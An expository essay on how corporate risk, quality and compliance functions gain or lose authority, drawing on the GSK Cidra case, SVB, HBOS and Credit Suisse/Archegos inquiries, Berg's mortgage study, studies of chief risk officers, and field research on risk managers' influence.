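In the pharmaceutical industry, the law gives quality units the power to reject a batch. In 2002, after the FDA sent GlaxoSmithKline a warning letter, the company assigned Cheryl Eckard, a manager in its global quality department, to help fix problems at its factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico. She reported contamination and bottles containing the wrong tablets, and she urged the company to stop shipping drugs from the plant. The company continued the shipments and dismissed her in 2003.

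Eckard then took her evidence to the government and filed a whistleblower lawsuit. In 2010 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $750 million, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty to distributing adulterated drugs. Her share was about $96 million. Much of the public account of her warnings comes from her lawsuit, in which she had a large financial interest, but the guilty plea supports her central complaint about the quality of the drugs. Section 211.22 gave her little help because she was recommending that the company suspend a factory's sales, a much larger decision than rejecting a batch and one the regulation does not assign to the quality unit.

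### How authority shrank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no CRO for about eight months of 2022, while rising interest rates were reducing the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review criticized the vacancy. It also found that the bank had changed the assumptions in its risk models to make its exposure look smaller, much as Credit Suisse had switched to a milder scenario. But the bank had exceeded its interest rate risk limits at times since 2017, when it did have a CRO, so the vacancy cannot be the whole explanation.

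These companies weakened their risk functions in several ways without changing their formal powers.

| How the function lost authority | Where it happened | What remained on paper |
|---|---|---|
| The top post stood empty | Silicon Valley Bank | The post and its duties |
| Budgets or staff numbers did not keep up with the business | TD Bank, Credit Suisse | The legal or internal duty to monitor |
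| Junior or short-term people replaced experienced ones | Credit Suisse, HBOS | The department and its seats on committees |
| The head came from sales | HBOS, Credit Suisse | The title and reporting line |
| Managers raised a limit or softened the measurement after a breach | HBOS, Credit Suisse; Silicon Valley Bank softened the measurement | A limit |
| A committee stopped meeting or set no deadlines | HBOS, Credit Suisse | The committee's mandate |
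| The function gave instructions to people who reported elsewhere | Equifax | The security policy |
| The person who objected lost the job | Cidra; alleged at HBOS | The right to object |

Repeated extensions are hard to resist because each one can look reasonable. Archegos had always met its margin calls, its shares seemed easy to sell, and Credit Suisse could in theory end the swaps at any time. A risk officer who accepts these arguments once has little basis for rejecting them a month later, when the client is only slightly further over the limit. If a rule stopped new trades after a fixed number of days, she would not have to win the argument again each month. After the loss, the bank introduced strict time limits for correcting breaches.

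A sales background is weaker evidence. At both banks, the person from sales also replaced more experienced risk staff or had too few of them, so the inquiries' findings can't separate the effect of a sales background from the effect of having less risk experience. Dawson's successors at HBOS didn't come from risk either, and the bank kept raising its limits.

### Why failures alone are weak evidence

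The FCA and PRA acknowledge that they judged HBOS with hindsight and that many of its arrangements were normal. Other large British banks kept their risk directors off the board, used the three lines of defense and paid executives without explicitly considering risk, and few had a group-wide statement of how much risk they would take. Since some of those banks survived, these arrangements alone cannot explain why HBOS failed. HBOS differed more clearly in its concentration in property and its reliance on market funding, which were business decisions. A stronger risk function might have prevented them, but a board that wanted growth might have overruled it.

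Several banks dealt with Archegos in the same week, so their losses allow a limited comparison. Bloomberg reported that Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street counterparts. Credit Suisse's investigators did not examine how risk staff worked at the other banks, so the difference might come from stronger risk functions elsewhere, higher margins agreed years earlier or faster selling of the shares.

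Investigators also look for warnings about the disaster that happened and have little reason to count warnings about disasters that didn't. HBOS's chairman, Lord Stevenson, said he had worried more about the retail and insurance businesses than about Corporate. If either had collapsed instead, an inquiry might have credited him with foresight. We can't tell how much attention Group Risk deserved without knowing how often its other warnings proved wrong.

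The witnesses have interests too. Andy Hornby, who succeeded Crosby as chief executive, said the risk director had a leading role in coordinating the bank's risk appetite, while Dawson said her department was hardly involved. Smith, who criticized Dawson's appointment, had applied for the same job. The two regulators published their findings seven years after the collapse, and the board minutes were summaries that often didn't show who was right.

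When a company commissions an inquiry, it also chooses the investigator. Credit Suisse's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to review the Archegos losses and gave it 90 days, according to the firm's *Credit Suisse publishes independent review of Archegos losses*. The firm found no fraud or illegal conduct by the bank's staff, and no evidence that anyone had warned the board about Archegos. These findings may be true, but they also suited the directors. Credit Suisse's *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021) presented publishing the report as a sign of the bank's openness. A Risk.net article, *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, said the law firm had largely validated what the bank had already done. But it added that British and American regulators later criticized the business just as sharply, which makes the main findings more credible.

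The reports that companies commissioned before a disaster did more harm. PwC's favorable review helped persuade the FSA to lower HBOS's capital requirement, and KPMG's preliminary findings helped persuade it to approve Dawson. HBOS had paid both firms to examine it, and the FSA treated their conclusions as a reason to look less closely itself.

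## What statistical studies show about stronger risk functions

Official inquiries mostly examine companies that failed. Statistical studies also include companies that did not, so they can test whether stronger risk functions are associated with less harm. Their results are hard to interpret, mainly because companies choose their own risk functions. A bank that plans to trade more derivatives may hire a chief risk officer (CRO) first, while a cautious bank may hire one and also take fewer risks. The CRO will appear to cause risk at the first bank and prevent it at the second, even with no influence at either.

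Risk managers at a large European bank handled the riskier mortgage applications, so a simple comparison of default rates can be misleading about whether they helped. Of the borrowers whose loans needed a risk manager's approval, 3.18% defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of those whose loans needed only a loan officer's. Many more of the first group might have defaulted without the risk managers.

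### When a risk manager decides the case

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) estimated how much difference a bank's risk managers made, using 76,372 loan applications from February 2008 to September 2011. A loan officer entered each applicant's details, and the bank's computer turned them into a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst). It also calculated the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The bank rejected anyone rated 9 or worse. Loan officers could approve most of the other applications themselves, but if the rating was too poor or the percentage too high, a risk manager made the final decision.

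The two sides had opposed incentives. Loan officers earned more by lending more. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and colleagues blamed them, not the loan officers, if too many borrowers defaulted. An unwritten commitment to accept a certain share of applications kept the risk managers from refusing everyone, and they approved about 80% of the cases they saw. Dewatripont and Tirole recommend opponents of this kind in their theory of advocates, although at this bank the risk managers also decided the cases.

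The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the documents, questioned the loan officer by email or telephone, and usually decided within a day or two. Each always dealt with the same branches and so could learn which loan officers to trust. In one case, a couple aged 45 with two expensive car loans and no down payment wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work. Nobody had budgeted for the repairs, and the risk manager refused. In another, a couple aged 30 on fixed-term contracts asked for €500,000, also with no down payment. The risk manager requested their CVs, saw excellent grades from top universities abroad, and approved the loan.

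Berg's evidence comes from a change in the bank's approval rules. Until the end of April 2009, only loans larger than the property's value needed a risk manager's approval. In May the bank extended the requirement to some smaller loans, including those for 90% to 100% of the property's value when the applicant was rated 6, 7 or 8. Applicants rated 5 still did not need approval for loans of that size. Applicants rated 5 and 6 are similar, so if defaults drop sharply from rating 5 to rating 6, the risk managers are the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

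| Rating, for loans of 90% to 100% of the property's value | Defaults on loans sought before May 2009 | Defaults on loans sought from May 2009 | Risk manager's approval needed from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | No |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | Yes |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | Yes |

Under the new rule, borrowers rated 6 defaulted less often than borrowers rated 5, despite their worse rating. Before the rule, they had defaulted about 1.5 times as often. If that ratio had continued, 6.6% would have defaulted. The actual rate was 2.54%, about 61% lower. Berg's full calculation, which allows for how defaults rise as ratings worsen, gives a 66% reduction in the odds of default.

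He also compared the loans that the new rule covered with loans whose treatment did not change. Defaults fell in both groups as the economy improved, but they fell much further among the covered loans. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives an estimated reduction of almost 60%. Defaults in the two groups followed similar trends before May 2009, and the extra drop came in that month, which suggests that the estimate does not just reflect a faster decline already under way among the covered loans.

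Loan officers could have biased the comparison by changing applicants' data. For example, an officer who expects an applicant rated 6 to be refused might raise the stated income until the rating becomes 5. If officers do this mostly for their weakest applicants, more bad loans end up among those that narrowly avoid needing approval, and the risk managers look more effective than they are. Berg could check for this because the bank's system kept each officer's first entries as well as the final ones. When he used the first entries to predict which loans would need approval, the estimated reduction fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, though the second estimate is less certain and is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

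He also avoided relying on the limit at 100% of the property's value, since an officer can get under it by slightly reducing the loan. He questioned the bank's staff at length to check that prices and other procedures did not change at the same thresholds.

It is surprising that risk managers could halve defaults while approving four in five applications. Suppose 5% of the applicants they reviewed would have defaulted, and only 2.5% of those they approved did. Then 15% of those they refused would have defaulted, six times the rate among those they approved. The risk managers may have been that good at spotting bad loans. Or some of the improvement may have come before they saw the applications, because a loan officer who expects a risk manager's review has reason to drop a hopeless application or ask the applicant for more money up front.

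In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg leaned toward this kind of explanation. He compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. He wrote that the Church rarely rejected a candidate because the advocate's presence was enough to make the other side behave. If the bank's loan officers reacted the same way, the 20% refusal rate understates the risk managers' influence, as Aghion and Tirole's warning about counting rejections would suggest.

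Fewer defaults do not necessarily leave a bank better off, since it could avoid them all by lending nothing. Berg argued that the refused loans would probably have lost money. He estimated that 15% of them would have defaulted within two years, although a formula in his footnote implies 10%. His argument holds even at 10%, or 5% a year. The bank expected to recover about 69% of such a loan after a default, so it would have lost around 1.5% of the money each year, against a typical margin of about 1%.

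Berg also tested two other explanations for the risk managers' effect. If they helped because they were more experienced, they should have made the most difference to applications from inexperienced loan officers. If loan officers were overlooking the faults of familiar customers, the effect should have been largest for existing customers. He found neither pattern and concluded that the opposed incentives were responsible. This fits the model of Landier and colleagues, in which a reviewer with no share in the upside restrains a trader best. But Berg had no comparison group of reviewers whose pay depended on lending volume, so he could not rule out that any careful second reader would have achieved part of the reduction.

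### Rank, pay and extreme losses

Banks do not publish who won each argument between a lender and a risk manager. Researchers who compare whole banks therefore have to judge a risk function's strength by what companies disclose about rank, pay and committees. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected this information by hand for 72 American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together the 72 held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli built an index with six components:

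- whether the company had a CRO, or someone equivalent, responsible for risk across all its businesses
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, leaving out stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board committee that oversaw risk had worked in banking or finance
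- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

Ellul and Yerramilli used a statistical procedure to combine the six measures into one number, based on how closely they moved together. Some of the pay figures are estimates, because companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. If the CRO ranked lower, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below the fifth executive's.

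The study measured extreme losses by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. The average bank's shares fell by 4.7% on those days. A bank whose index was higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of a typical difference, had losses about 5% smaller in the following year, so its shares would fall by roughly 4.4% instead of 4.7%.

The banks with strong risk functions might simply have been more cautious. To allow for this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any culture that stays the same. The link grew stronger, and an increase of one standard deviation in the strength of the risk function was associated with 13% smaller losses. The comparison cannot remove the effect of a change in culture, such as when a new chief executive promotes the CRO and sells the riskiest assets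 in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli thought such changes probably mattered, but two further tests suggested that they were not the whole explanation.

Strong risk functions also seem to have helped banks in the financial crisis. Banks whose risk functions scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had smaller extreme losses, fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. They also held fewer of the private mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but that link disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionate holdings of the very largest banks.

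Two other findings, both taken here from other researchers' summaries, also link stronger risk functions to better results. Ellul and Yerramilli report that Keys and colleagues (2009) found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the total pay of the five top executives. Elsewhere, however, they say this measure captured the power of the chief financial officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found better stock returns in 2007 and 2008 at banks whose CRO reported to the board, while having a risk committee made no difference. High pay and access to the board may give risk officers more influence, or boards may grant them to officers who are already influential.

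Ellul and Yerramilli's data also allow a test of whether incidents that cause painful losses persuade managers to strengthen risk functions. The Russian financial crisis of 1998 hurt some American banks much more than others, but the worst-hit banks did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did by 2000, from 2000 to 2003 or from 2003 to 2006. Their risk functions were also weaker than those of other banks between 1999 and 2009.

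Ellul and Yerramilli think this shows that banks have fairly rigid business models and do not learn much from losses. A bad year may therefore not bring a risk officer more authority. Incidents may still help, since risk functions became stronger across the whole industry after 1999, with the largest jump in 2000. The Russian crisis may have frightened every bank, including those that lost little, but a law that let banks enter new businesses took effect around the same time and may also explain the change. An internal failure that a risk officer had warned about in writing also strengthens her case for more authority more than a fall in the bank's share price does.

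### When a bank appoints a chief risk officer

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined what happened when banks created the post of CRO, using data on the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which banks had traded for much longer.

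Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that many of the new officers were trying to maximize risk-adjusted returns, the profit earned for each unit of risk. Risk managers had become influential in the turbulent 1980s but lost influence in the boom of the 1990s, when few executives feared a catastrophe. They responded by adopting this goal and presenting themselves as people who could increase profits. Many still held it when new laws in the early 2000s led banks to promote risk experts.

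Suppose a trading desk is allowed to lose up to $100 million in a bad month and holds positions that could lose $60 million. A CRO who wants to prevent disasters is glad to have the remaining $40 million as a safety margin. One who wants to maximize returns sees it as unused capacity that earns shareholders nothing, and encourages the desk to use it. A Newswise release on the study quotes Pernell as saying that CROs saw derivatives as tools for bringing risk "up to the edge of allowable limits." If the bank has underestimated the risk, a desk operating that close to its limit could lose more than the limit allows.

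The other explanation, which Pernell and colleagues call organizational licensing, is that trading desk managers may watch their own positions less closely once the bank has a senior executive for risk, because they feel that someone else is managing the problem. Critics of the three lines of defense have made a similar argument about spreading responsibility over several groups. Desk managers could become less careful even if the CRO was cautious, so the two explanations call for different remedies. A bank could address the first by giving the CRO a different goal, but to address the second it would have to hold desk managers responsible for their own losses.

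The figures show what banks held, not what anyone was thinking, so neither explanation follows directly from them. The banks may also have hired CROs because they were already expanding into complex derivatives. One of Ellul and Yerramilli's analyses gives this some support, since banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk functions the next year. According to the University of Toronto, many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered whether Canadian CROs had different goals or whether chief executives and investors there had restrained them.

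A law that makes banks appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) offers a cleaner test, because banks without one did not choose when to appoint one. Dodd-Frank required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. Balasubramanyan and colleagues followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared large banks that had to make a change with large banks that already complied, and measured risk mainly by how much the banks' share prices moved from day to day.

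Of 52 banks above the committee threshold, 14 had no risk committee in 2010 and the other 38 did. Risk fell in both groups after the act, and setting up a committee did not make the 14 any safer relative to the 38. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks just above and just below $10 billion, as Berg had done with ratings, and found no sudden difference in risk.

There is much less evidence on CROs. Only four of the 23 largest banks lacked one in 2010, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not run the threshold test because only three banks near $50 billion were usable. The four banks that appointed a CRO appeared to become riskier relative to the others, by 23% of the median bank's risk. But risk had risen more during the financial crisis at the banks that already had CROs, so it had further to fall afterwards. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was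 no longer statistically significant. The results therefore give no good reason to think that requiring a CRO makes a bank riskier, but they are too uncertain to show that it has no effect.

The banks that the law forced to act were also unusual. They had gone through the worst financial crisis in decades without a risk committee or a CRO, and may have done as little as the rules allowed. A committee imposed on unwilling directors could well achieve less than one that a board sets up because it is worried. But even voluntary committees may not achieve much. Hines and Peters, in a 2015 study cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, looked at financial institutions that chose to form risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

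Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest two explanations for their result. After examining their risks more closely, some banks may have decided to take less risk while others decided they could bear more, so the changes canceled out. Or banks may have appointed people without giving them any power. The average number of mentions of "risk" in a bank's filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, which could mean that directors were paying more attention to it or only that they wanted to look as if they were.

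### Does the power to decide explain the difference?

These studies may reach different results because a risk officer helps when she decides cases but does little when she only holds a title. The results fit this explanation fairly well.

| Study | What the researchers knew about the risk function | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg | Risk managers made the final decision on certain loans | Mortgage defaults | A reduction of more than half |
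| Ellul and Yerramilli | The CRO's rank and pay, and the board committee's experience and activity | Share price losses on the worst days | Losses 5% to 13% smaller for a typical difference in strength |
| Pernell and colleagues | Whether the bank had a CRO | Holdings of derivatives | More of the riskiest kinds |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the bank had a CRO or a risk committee | Daily movements in share prices | No reliable effect |

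The first two rows may differ partly because a large effect on a few decisions can look modest across a whole company. Only 8% of the 31,603 mortgages that Berg's bank granted needed a risk manager's approval. If the risk managers halved defaults on those loans, the bank's overall default rate fell from about 3.1% to 2.8%, a reduction of 8%. Share price losses are not the same as defaults, but a study that depends on 14 banks, or four, could easily miss an effect of that size.

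Studies also define a CRO differently. Ellul and Yerramilli included chief credit officers and chief compliance officers with company-wide responsibilities. Every bank in their sample had a CRO by that definition by 2008, so late in their period their index mostly reflected differences in rank, pay and committees. Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the title, so their results are about titles by design. They could not tell from company filings whether the person reported to the chief executive and the risk committee, as the law required.

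Pernell and colleagues' study fits this account less well. Pernell told the University of Toronto that banks had made the risk experts executives and given them "a lot more power." If she is right, the CROs had real authority and some of them used it to promote risk. Their goals differed from those of the risk managers at Berg's bank. The new CROs wanted to show that they could raise returns, while Berg's risk managers took the blame for defaults and earned nothing extra when lending grew.

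A risk function may therefore need both the right to decide and a reason to refuse. This would explain Berg's large effect and the growth of risky derivatives under CROs, but none of these researchers tested the combination. A bank could test it by giving every risk manager the same veto and tying only some managers' pay to lending volume. If more loans defaulted under the managers paid for volume, incentives would matter even when risk managers have a veto.

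Other explanations remain possible. The studies measured different things, and a bank can hold more derivatives without suffering larger losses, for instance because it uses them to offset other risks. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more derivatives trading had very slightly smaller extreme losses, though they did not single out the risky kinds that worried Pernell and colleagues. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), an early version of the paper, covered 74 banks and reported less derivatives trading at those with strong risk functions, but the later version found no significant link.

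Timing may matter too. Ellul and Yerramilli found that risk functions made the most difference to returns during the crisis, when risks that banks had ignored turned into losses. Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly studied changes made after the crisis, in calmer years when supervisors were already stress-testing every large bank. A CRO may have had less left to prevent in those years, or the benefit may not show until the next crisis.

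The kind of decision could matter as much as who makes it. Mortgages are numerous and similar, and it is often clear within two years which ones were bad. A risk manager who reviews hundreds of them can learn from her mistakes, and Berg could measure how good her decisions were. An executive judging whether a bank should double its commercial property lending has few comparable cases to learn from. She may also have to oppose the chief executive, whereas Berg's risk managers only had to overrule a loan officer on a single mortgage. Their success is therefore better evidence for a veto over routine cases than for a veto over a company's strategy.

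A study of CISOs and data breaches would have most of the same problems. Some companies, such as Target, hired their first CISO only after a breach, so a simple comparison could make CISOs look like a cause of breaches. A senior CISO with a large staff may also detect intrusions that another company would miss, and her company would report more of them as a result. Berg's method would be more informative. If a software company required its security team to approve every release above a certain risk score, researchers could compare the flaws that later affected customers in releases just above and just below that score, provided they could also see what the product teams first entered.

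## What field studies show about how risk staff gain influence

Statistical studies can count chief risk officers (CROs) and compare their pay, but they can't show whether anyone acts on a CRO's reports. Field researchers try to find out by interviewing risk staff and their colleagues, sometimes while based at the company. They study too few companies to tell how common a practice is, but they can trace how specialists built a risk model, which managers fought it, and when it began to affect bonuses.

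Their findings mostly concern two of the nine tactics, toolmaking and embedded staff such as Microsoft's deputy security chiefs.

### Saxon and Anglo

*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) reports a five-year study of risk managers at two British banks. Earlier researchers had mostly explained experts' influence by structure, such as who reports to whom, or by personal connections. Hall and colleagues added toolmaking, meaning how risk managers adopt, use and rework their tools. In their account, a company's experts compete for managers' attention, and tools can help them win it.

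*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compares the risk departments of two banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The departments had equal influence on paper, but in practice Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialty.

Saxon's risk managers kept looking inside and outside the bank for important issues they could help with. They then built tools that spread their expertise, such as a quarterly risk report. They kept control of each tool's design but included business managers' insights and made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers did only some of these things well.

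The loan with two interest rates shows why it matters both that managers contribute to a report and who controls its design. Suppose risk staff send the head of lending forty pages of default statistics every quarter, and he files them unread. When they ask what would help him plan, he says he wants to know which branches will have trouble in six months. They give him a single page that ranks the branches and also shows the share of sales calls in which staff left out the second rate. He reads the page for the ranking and sees the other figure too. If he could delete that figure, he might still like the report, but it would do little for the borrowers.

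In *The dynamics of (dis)integrated risk management*, Arena, Arnaboldi and Palermo summarize the five-year study as a contrast between two kinds of risk manager. Some focused on regulatory requirements and used formal, standardized tools, while others worked closely with front-line staff and preferred simple tools to sophisticated models. Arena and colleagues object to the study's unexamined assumption that experts can shape tools to extend their own reach.

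In their review of this research in *Enterprise risk management*, Jabbour, Cullen and Crawford (2025) note that managers' trust in a risk department sometimes rests on its tools and sometimes on a person such as the CRO. The difference matters when people leave, because a tool such as a quarterly report can stay in use after its author has gone. HBOS had three risk directors in less than four years, and managers who had learned to trust one had to start again with the next.

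A comparison of two banks cannot separate the effect of the risk managers' skills from other differences, such as a chief executive who was more willing to listen. Tools may not always be necessary. Jabbour and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Mikes of a chief risk officer outside the financial sector who had limited formal authority and few resources, but got managers to take on risk work by encouraging them to talk about risks, without marketing tools to the rest of the organization.

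### How Fraser Bank's capital model reached the bonuses

Mikes (2011) gives a detailed history of one tool in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*. Between 2001 and 2005, she conducted 75 interviews with senior staff at two large banks, which she called Fraser Bank and Goethebank. Goethebank gave her an office in its risk department, Fraser let her attend an internal workshop, and both gave her internal documents.

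The tool was Fraser's model of economic capital, an estimate of how much a business could lose in a very bad year. Central risk staff estimated the range of possible losses for each kind of lending, and later for other risks such as computer failures, and combined the estimates into a total. The bank could then assign capital to each business unit and judge the unit by its economic profit, the profit left after a charge for that capital.

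Suppose a unit earns 30 million, the model assigns it 200 million of capital, and the bank charges 10% on that capital. The unit's economic profit is 10 million. If the risk staff decide that the unit needs 350 million, the charge rises to 35 million and the profit becomes a loss of 5 million, although the unit has sold as much as before. Its managers therefore have a strong reason to dispute the model.

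Fraser, a bank, grew quickly in the mid-1990s, and a growing amount of its economic capital was not assigned to any unit. The specialists who ran the capital model believed that some units were taking more risk than their past results implied, so they proposed a new way of dividing the capital. The fastest-growing unit, which also earned the largest profit, called its new share unacceptably high. For two years its experts attacked the method because it was unique to Fraser, and accused the head of the capital team of pursuing a vendetta. He had presented the method at industry conferences as leading edge and could not believe that his own bank was resisting it. Eventually he and his team left.

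In 2002, after the first team's defeat, 8% of Fraser's economic capital was still not allocated to any unit, and planners feared that investors would ask why. A new group risk director gave the model to a physicist who had worked in the unit that defeated the first team. The physicist asked for a steering group that included the most powerful units, the risk director and the finance director. They settled on a method about as sophisticated as the industry average. It raised every division's capital allocation without radically changing any division's share, and the steering group approved it unanimously in November 2002. In 2007 the bank's director of risk analytics told Mikes that pay depended mainly on growth in economic profit.

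Landier and colleagues proposed a capital charge as a way to restrain traders, but conceded that it works badly when information is poor. Fraser's history adds that a powerful unit will fight over the information. Mikes thinks the risk staff may have assigned the fast-growing unit less capital than they wanted to. In the example above, a compromise at 250 million would raise the unit's annual charge by 5 million, a third of the increase under the stricter model. That may still be a good bargain because the bank would actually collect the 5 million, but it is a bad one if the first team was right and the unit's risk was large enough to threaten the bank. The study doesn't contain enough evidence to tell whether that was the case.

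### Risks outside the model

Even after 2002, Fraser's risk staff stayed out of the bank's major strategic decisions. They had defined their job as measuring risks, and a powerful planning department claimed the rest. To see whether this was typical, Mikes conducted 53 more interviews at five other banks between 2006 and 2010. She found that some risk officers tried to measure as much as possible and trusted the results, while others used models as rough indicators and relied on experience to imagine what could go wrong.

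| Bank | Main approach | Where risk staff had influence |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser | Measurement | Pay and performance targets |
| A | Measurement | Board reports on trends in expected loan losses |
| B | Measurement | Annual risk limits for each division |
| C | Measurement | Board discussions of the largest positions during the financial crisis |
| Goethebank | Judgment | The agenda of the board's risk committee |
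| D | Judgment | Quarterly reviews of country managers |
| E | Judgment | Approval of every large corporate loan |

The limits of measurement became clear in the crisis. Banks A and B suffered significant losses, and their risk officers pointed out that strategy had been the board's responsibility. Bank B's director of risk methods said he had not even suggested the decisions that might have avoided the losses, "because it's not my job." A department that confines itself to what it can measure protects its independence and its reputation for accuracy, but it also has an excuse for saying nothing about what it can't measure.

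Bank C's CRO gained a part in the board's discussions by giving up some accuracy to provide timely information. Every morning at nine he received a report on nine positions, each of which could cost the bank half a billion in a quarter. The accountants would have needed months to verify the figures, so he used them without waiting, accepting that they might be wrong.

At Goethebank, the CRO had only about 30 people at headquarters. He shared his place before the board with the head of the credit department, which had 1,430 staff, and used it to raise subjects that no model covered, such as whether the bank should expand abroad. In the insurance division, the risk committee's schedule allowed 15 to 30 minutes for statistics and 45 to 90 minutes for special topics, during which line managers had to explain their own risks to people who might disagree.

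Bank E went furthest, requiring risk officers to sign off on each deal. It made loans of close to a billion dollars, and a single one could have destroyed the bank. Its deputy CRO recalled turning down a sugar company whose finances looked good but depended on government subsidies. People grumbled. Later the subsidies ended and the company failed, but by his account nobody gave him "a high five." In a drug factory, a laboratory test would have supplied evidence, but he had only his own judgment to set against the borrower's healthy accounts. The sign-off rule let him block the loan on that judgment.

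Chief risk officers (CROs) do not seem to need sophisticated models to have influence. For *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes surveyed and interviewed senior risk officers at fifteen large banks in 2006 and 2007. Of the eight CROs most involved in strategy, four had advanced models and four did not. Another bank had completed its methods for judging units by risk-adjusted results, but its CRO had comparatively little part in strategy.

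Risk managers who build tools can also include values in them that are hard to express in money. In *Toolmaking in Risk Management*, Mikes followed risk managers at two Canadian organizations who built a "risk appetite radar" to bring several core values into decisions. The tool became established there even though people elsewhere were still confused about what risk appetite meant.

### Menial work and unwelcome colleagues

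Embedded staff instead start with the advantage of being there every week. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compared two groups of specialists who oversaw compliance in university laboratories. Both groups had formal authority and dealt with the same researchers, so differences between the researchers cannot explain why one group did better.

The successful group did its own scut work, the menial part of the job, as well as the skilled part. The other group outsourced everyday scut work and met researchers mostly at annual inspections and training sessions. Researchers complained to management about this second group, and it eventually lost its jurisdiction. Huising concludes that doing menial work helps make people willing to follow the orders specialists have a right to give, and she doubts that expertise alone can do this.

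Suppose a specialist collects a laboratory's hazardous waste every week. When she sees an unlabeled bottle, she asks the student to label it and perhaps shows him how. An inspector who comes once a year finds thirty unlabeled bottles and reports them to the head of the laboratory. The specialist's weekly visits prevent most unlabeled bottles from accumulating, and the researchers also know her as someone who takes away their waste.

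This evidence is encouraging for embedded staff, but complying with a laboratory rule may take a researcher only a few minutes, whereas a banker who gives up a client loses six months' work. Even a lot of help with paperwork probably wouldn't make the banker give up the client gladly.

Ethics and compliance officers are often less welcome. Treviño and colleagues (2014), in *Legitimating the legitimate*, found that companies had hired most of these officers in response to outside challenges to the company's legitimacy, and that the officers then faced major challenges to their own legitimacy inside the company. Steven Sampson, who did field research in the compliance industry, likewise traces the position to US regulation, the enforcement of anti-bribery laws and corruption scandals. Outside enforcement can therefore lead companies to create the job without convincing colleagues that they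 need the officer.

Part of the difficulty is that some managers find ethical questions harder to discuss and easier to ignore, as Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of Treviño's co-authors, explained in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (University of Kansas, 2017). *Growth through ethical identity work* (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, 2024), which drew mainly on interviews, found that officers feel pulled between personal and impersonal ways of dealing with colleagues. The paper describes this pull as arising in a tense relationship, where colleagues see the officers as a threat and the officers feel threatened in return.

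Both approaches have drawbacks. An officer who jokes with the sales team may hear about a questionable payment early, but she will find it harder to report a friend. If she quotes the policy and keeps her distance, she can refuse requests more easily, but people will tell her less.

### Whether useful staff stop objecting

Critics of both tactics fear that risk staff who make themselves useful will come to depend on the people they check and so stop objecting. In her study of fifteen banks, Mikes also warned that too much emphasis on advising the business might weaken a risk department's ability to police it.

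Supporters reply that staff whom nobody consults cannot object in time. By the time an outsider hears of a product, the team may already have built it and promised it to customers, so a change that would once have taken a day can now cost a quarter's sales. Distance has another drawback. In the same study, Mikes warned that risk departments that rely too heavily on regulation may lose credibility as partners, and some senior risk officers complained that large compliance projects had created bureaucracy that interfered with their real work.

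The critics can point to Fraser, where the risk staff won acceptance with a method that no division found too painful, and to Bank C's CRO, who by 2010 was widely considered a likely candidate for chief executive. A risk officer with such prospects has reason to avoid making enemies, as risk officers did at HBOS. Another CRO, one of the fifteen, had a pivotal role in his bank's decision to enter the Chinese market and helped it buy a stake in a bank there. He may have improved the deal, but he would have had to criticize his own work if it went wrong.

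None of these cases shows an officer approving something she believed to be dangerous. Official inquiries come closer to showing this, such as the one into Credit Suisse, where a risk unit whose head came from sales let Archegos exceed its limits for months. Interviews are a poor way to find such behavior because officers who have gradually stopped objecting may not have noticed the change, or may not admit it.

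Risk management can also become too integrated into everyday work. Arena and colleagues studied two large organizations in Italy between 2004 and 2011. In one, risk management became so much a part of ordinary control processes that it no longer produced visible evidence of risks. Directors and regulators would have had little written record of what had worried the risk staff. The other organization used standard templates that everyone could see, but they did not suit local needs, and some risks fit none of the categories.

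The supporters have the better direct evidence on distance. In three cases, independence left staff free to object but did not get others to listen. In Huising's study, the outsourcing group kept away from everyday work and lost its jurisdiction. Fraser's first capital team refused to be talked out of its numbers, and the bank did not use them for years. At Bank B, risk staff kept their distance from strategy and had no part in the most important decisions.

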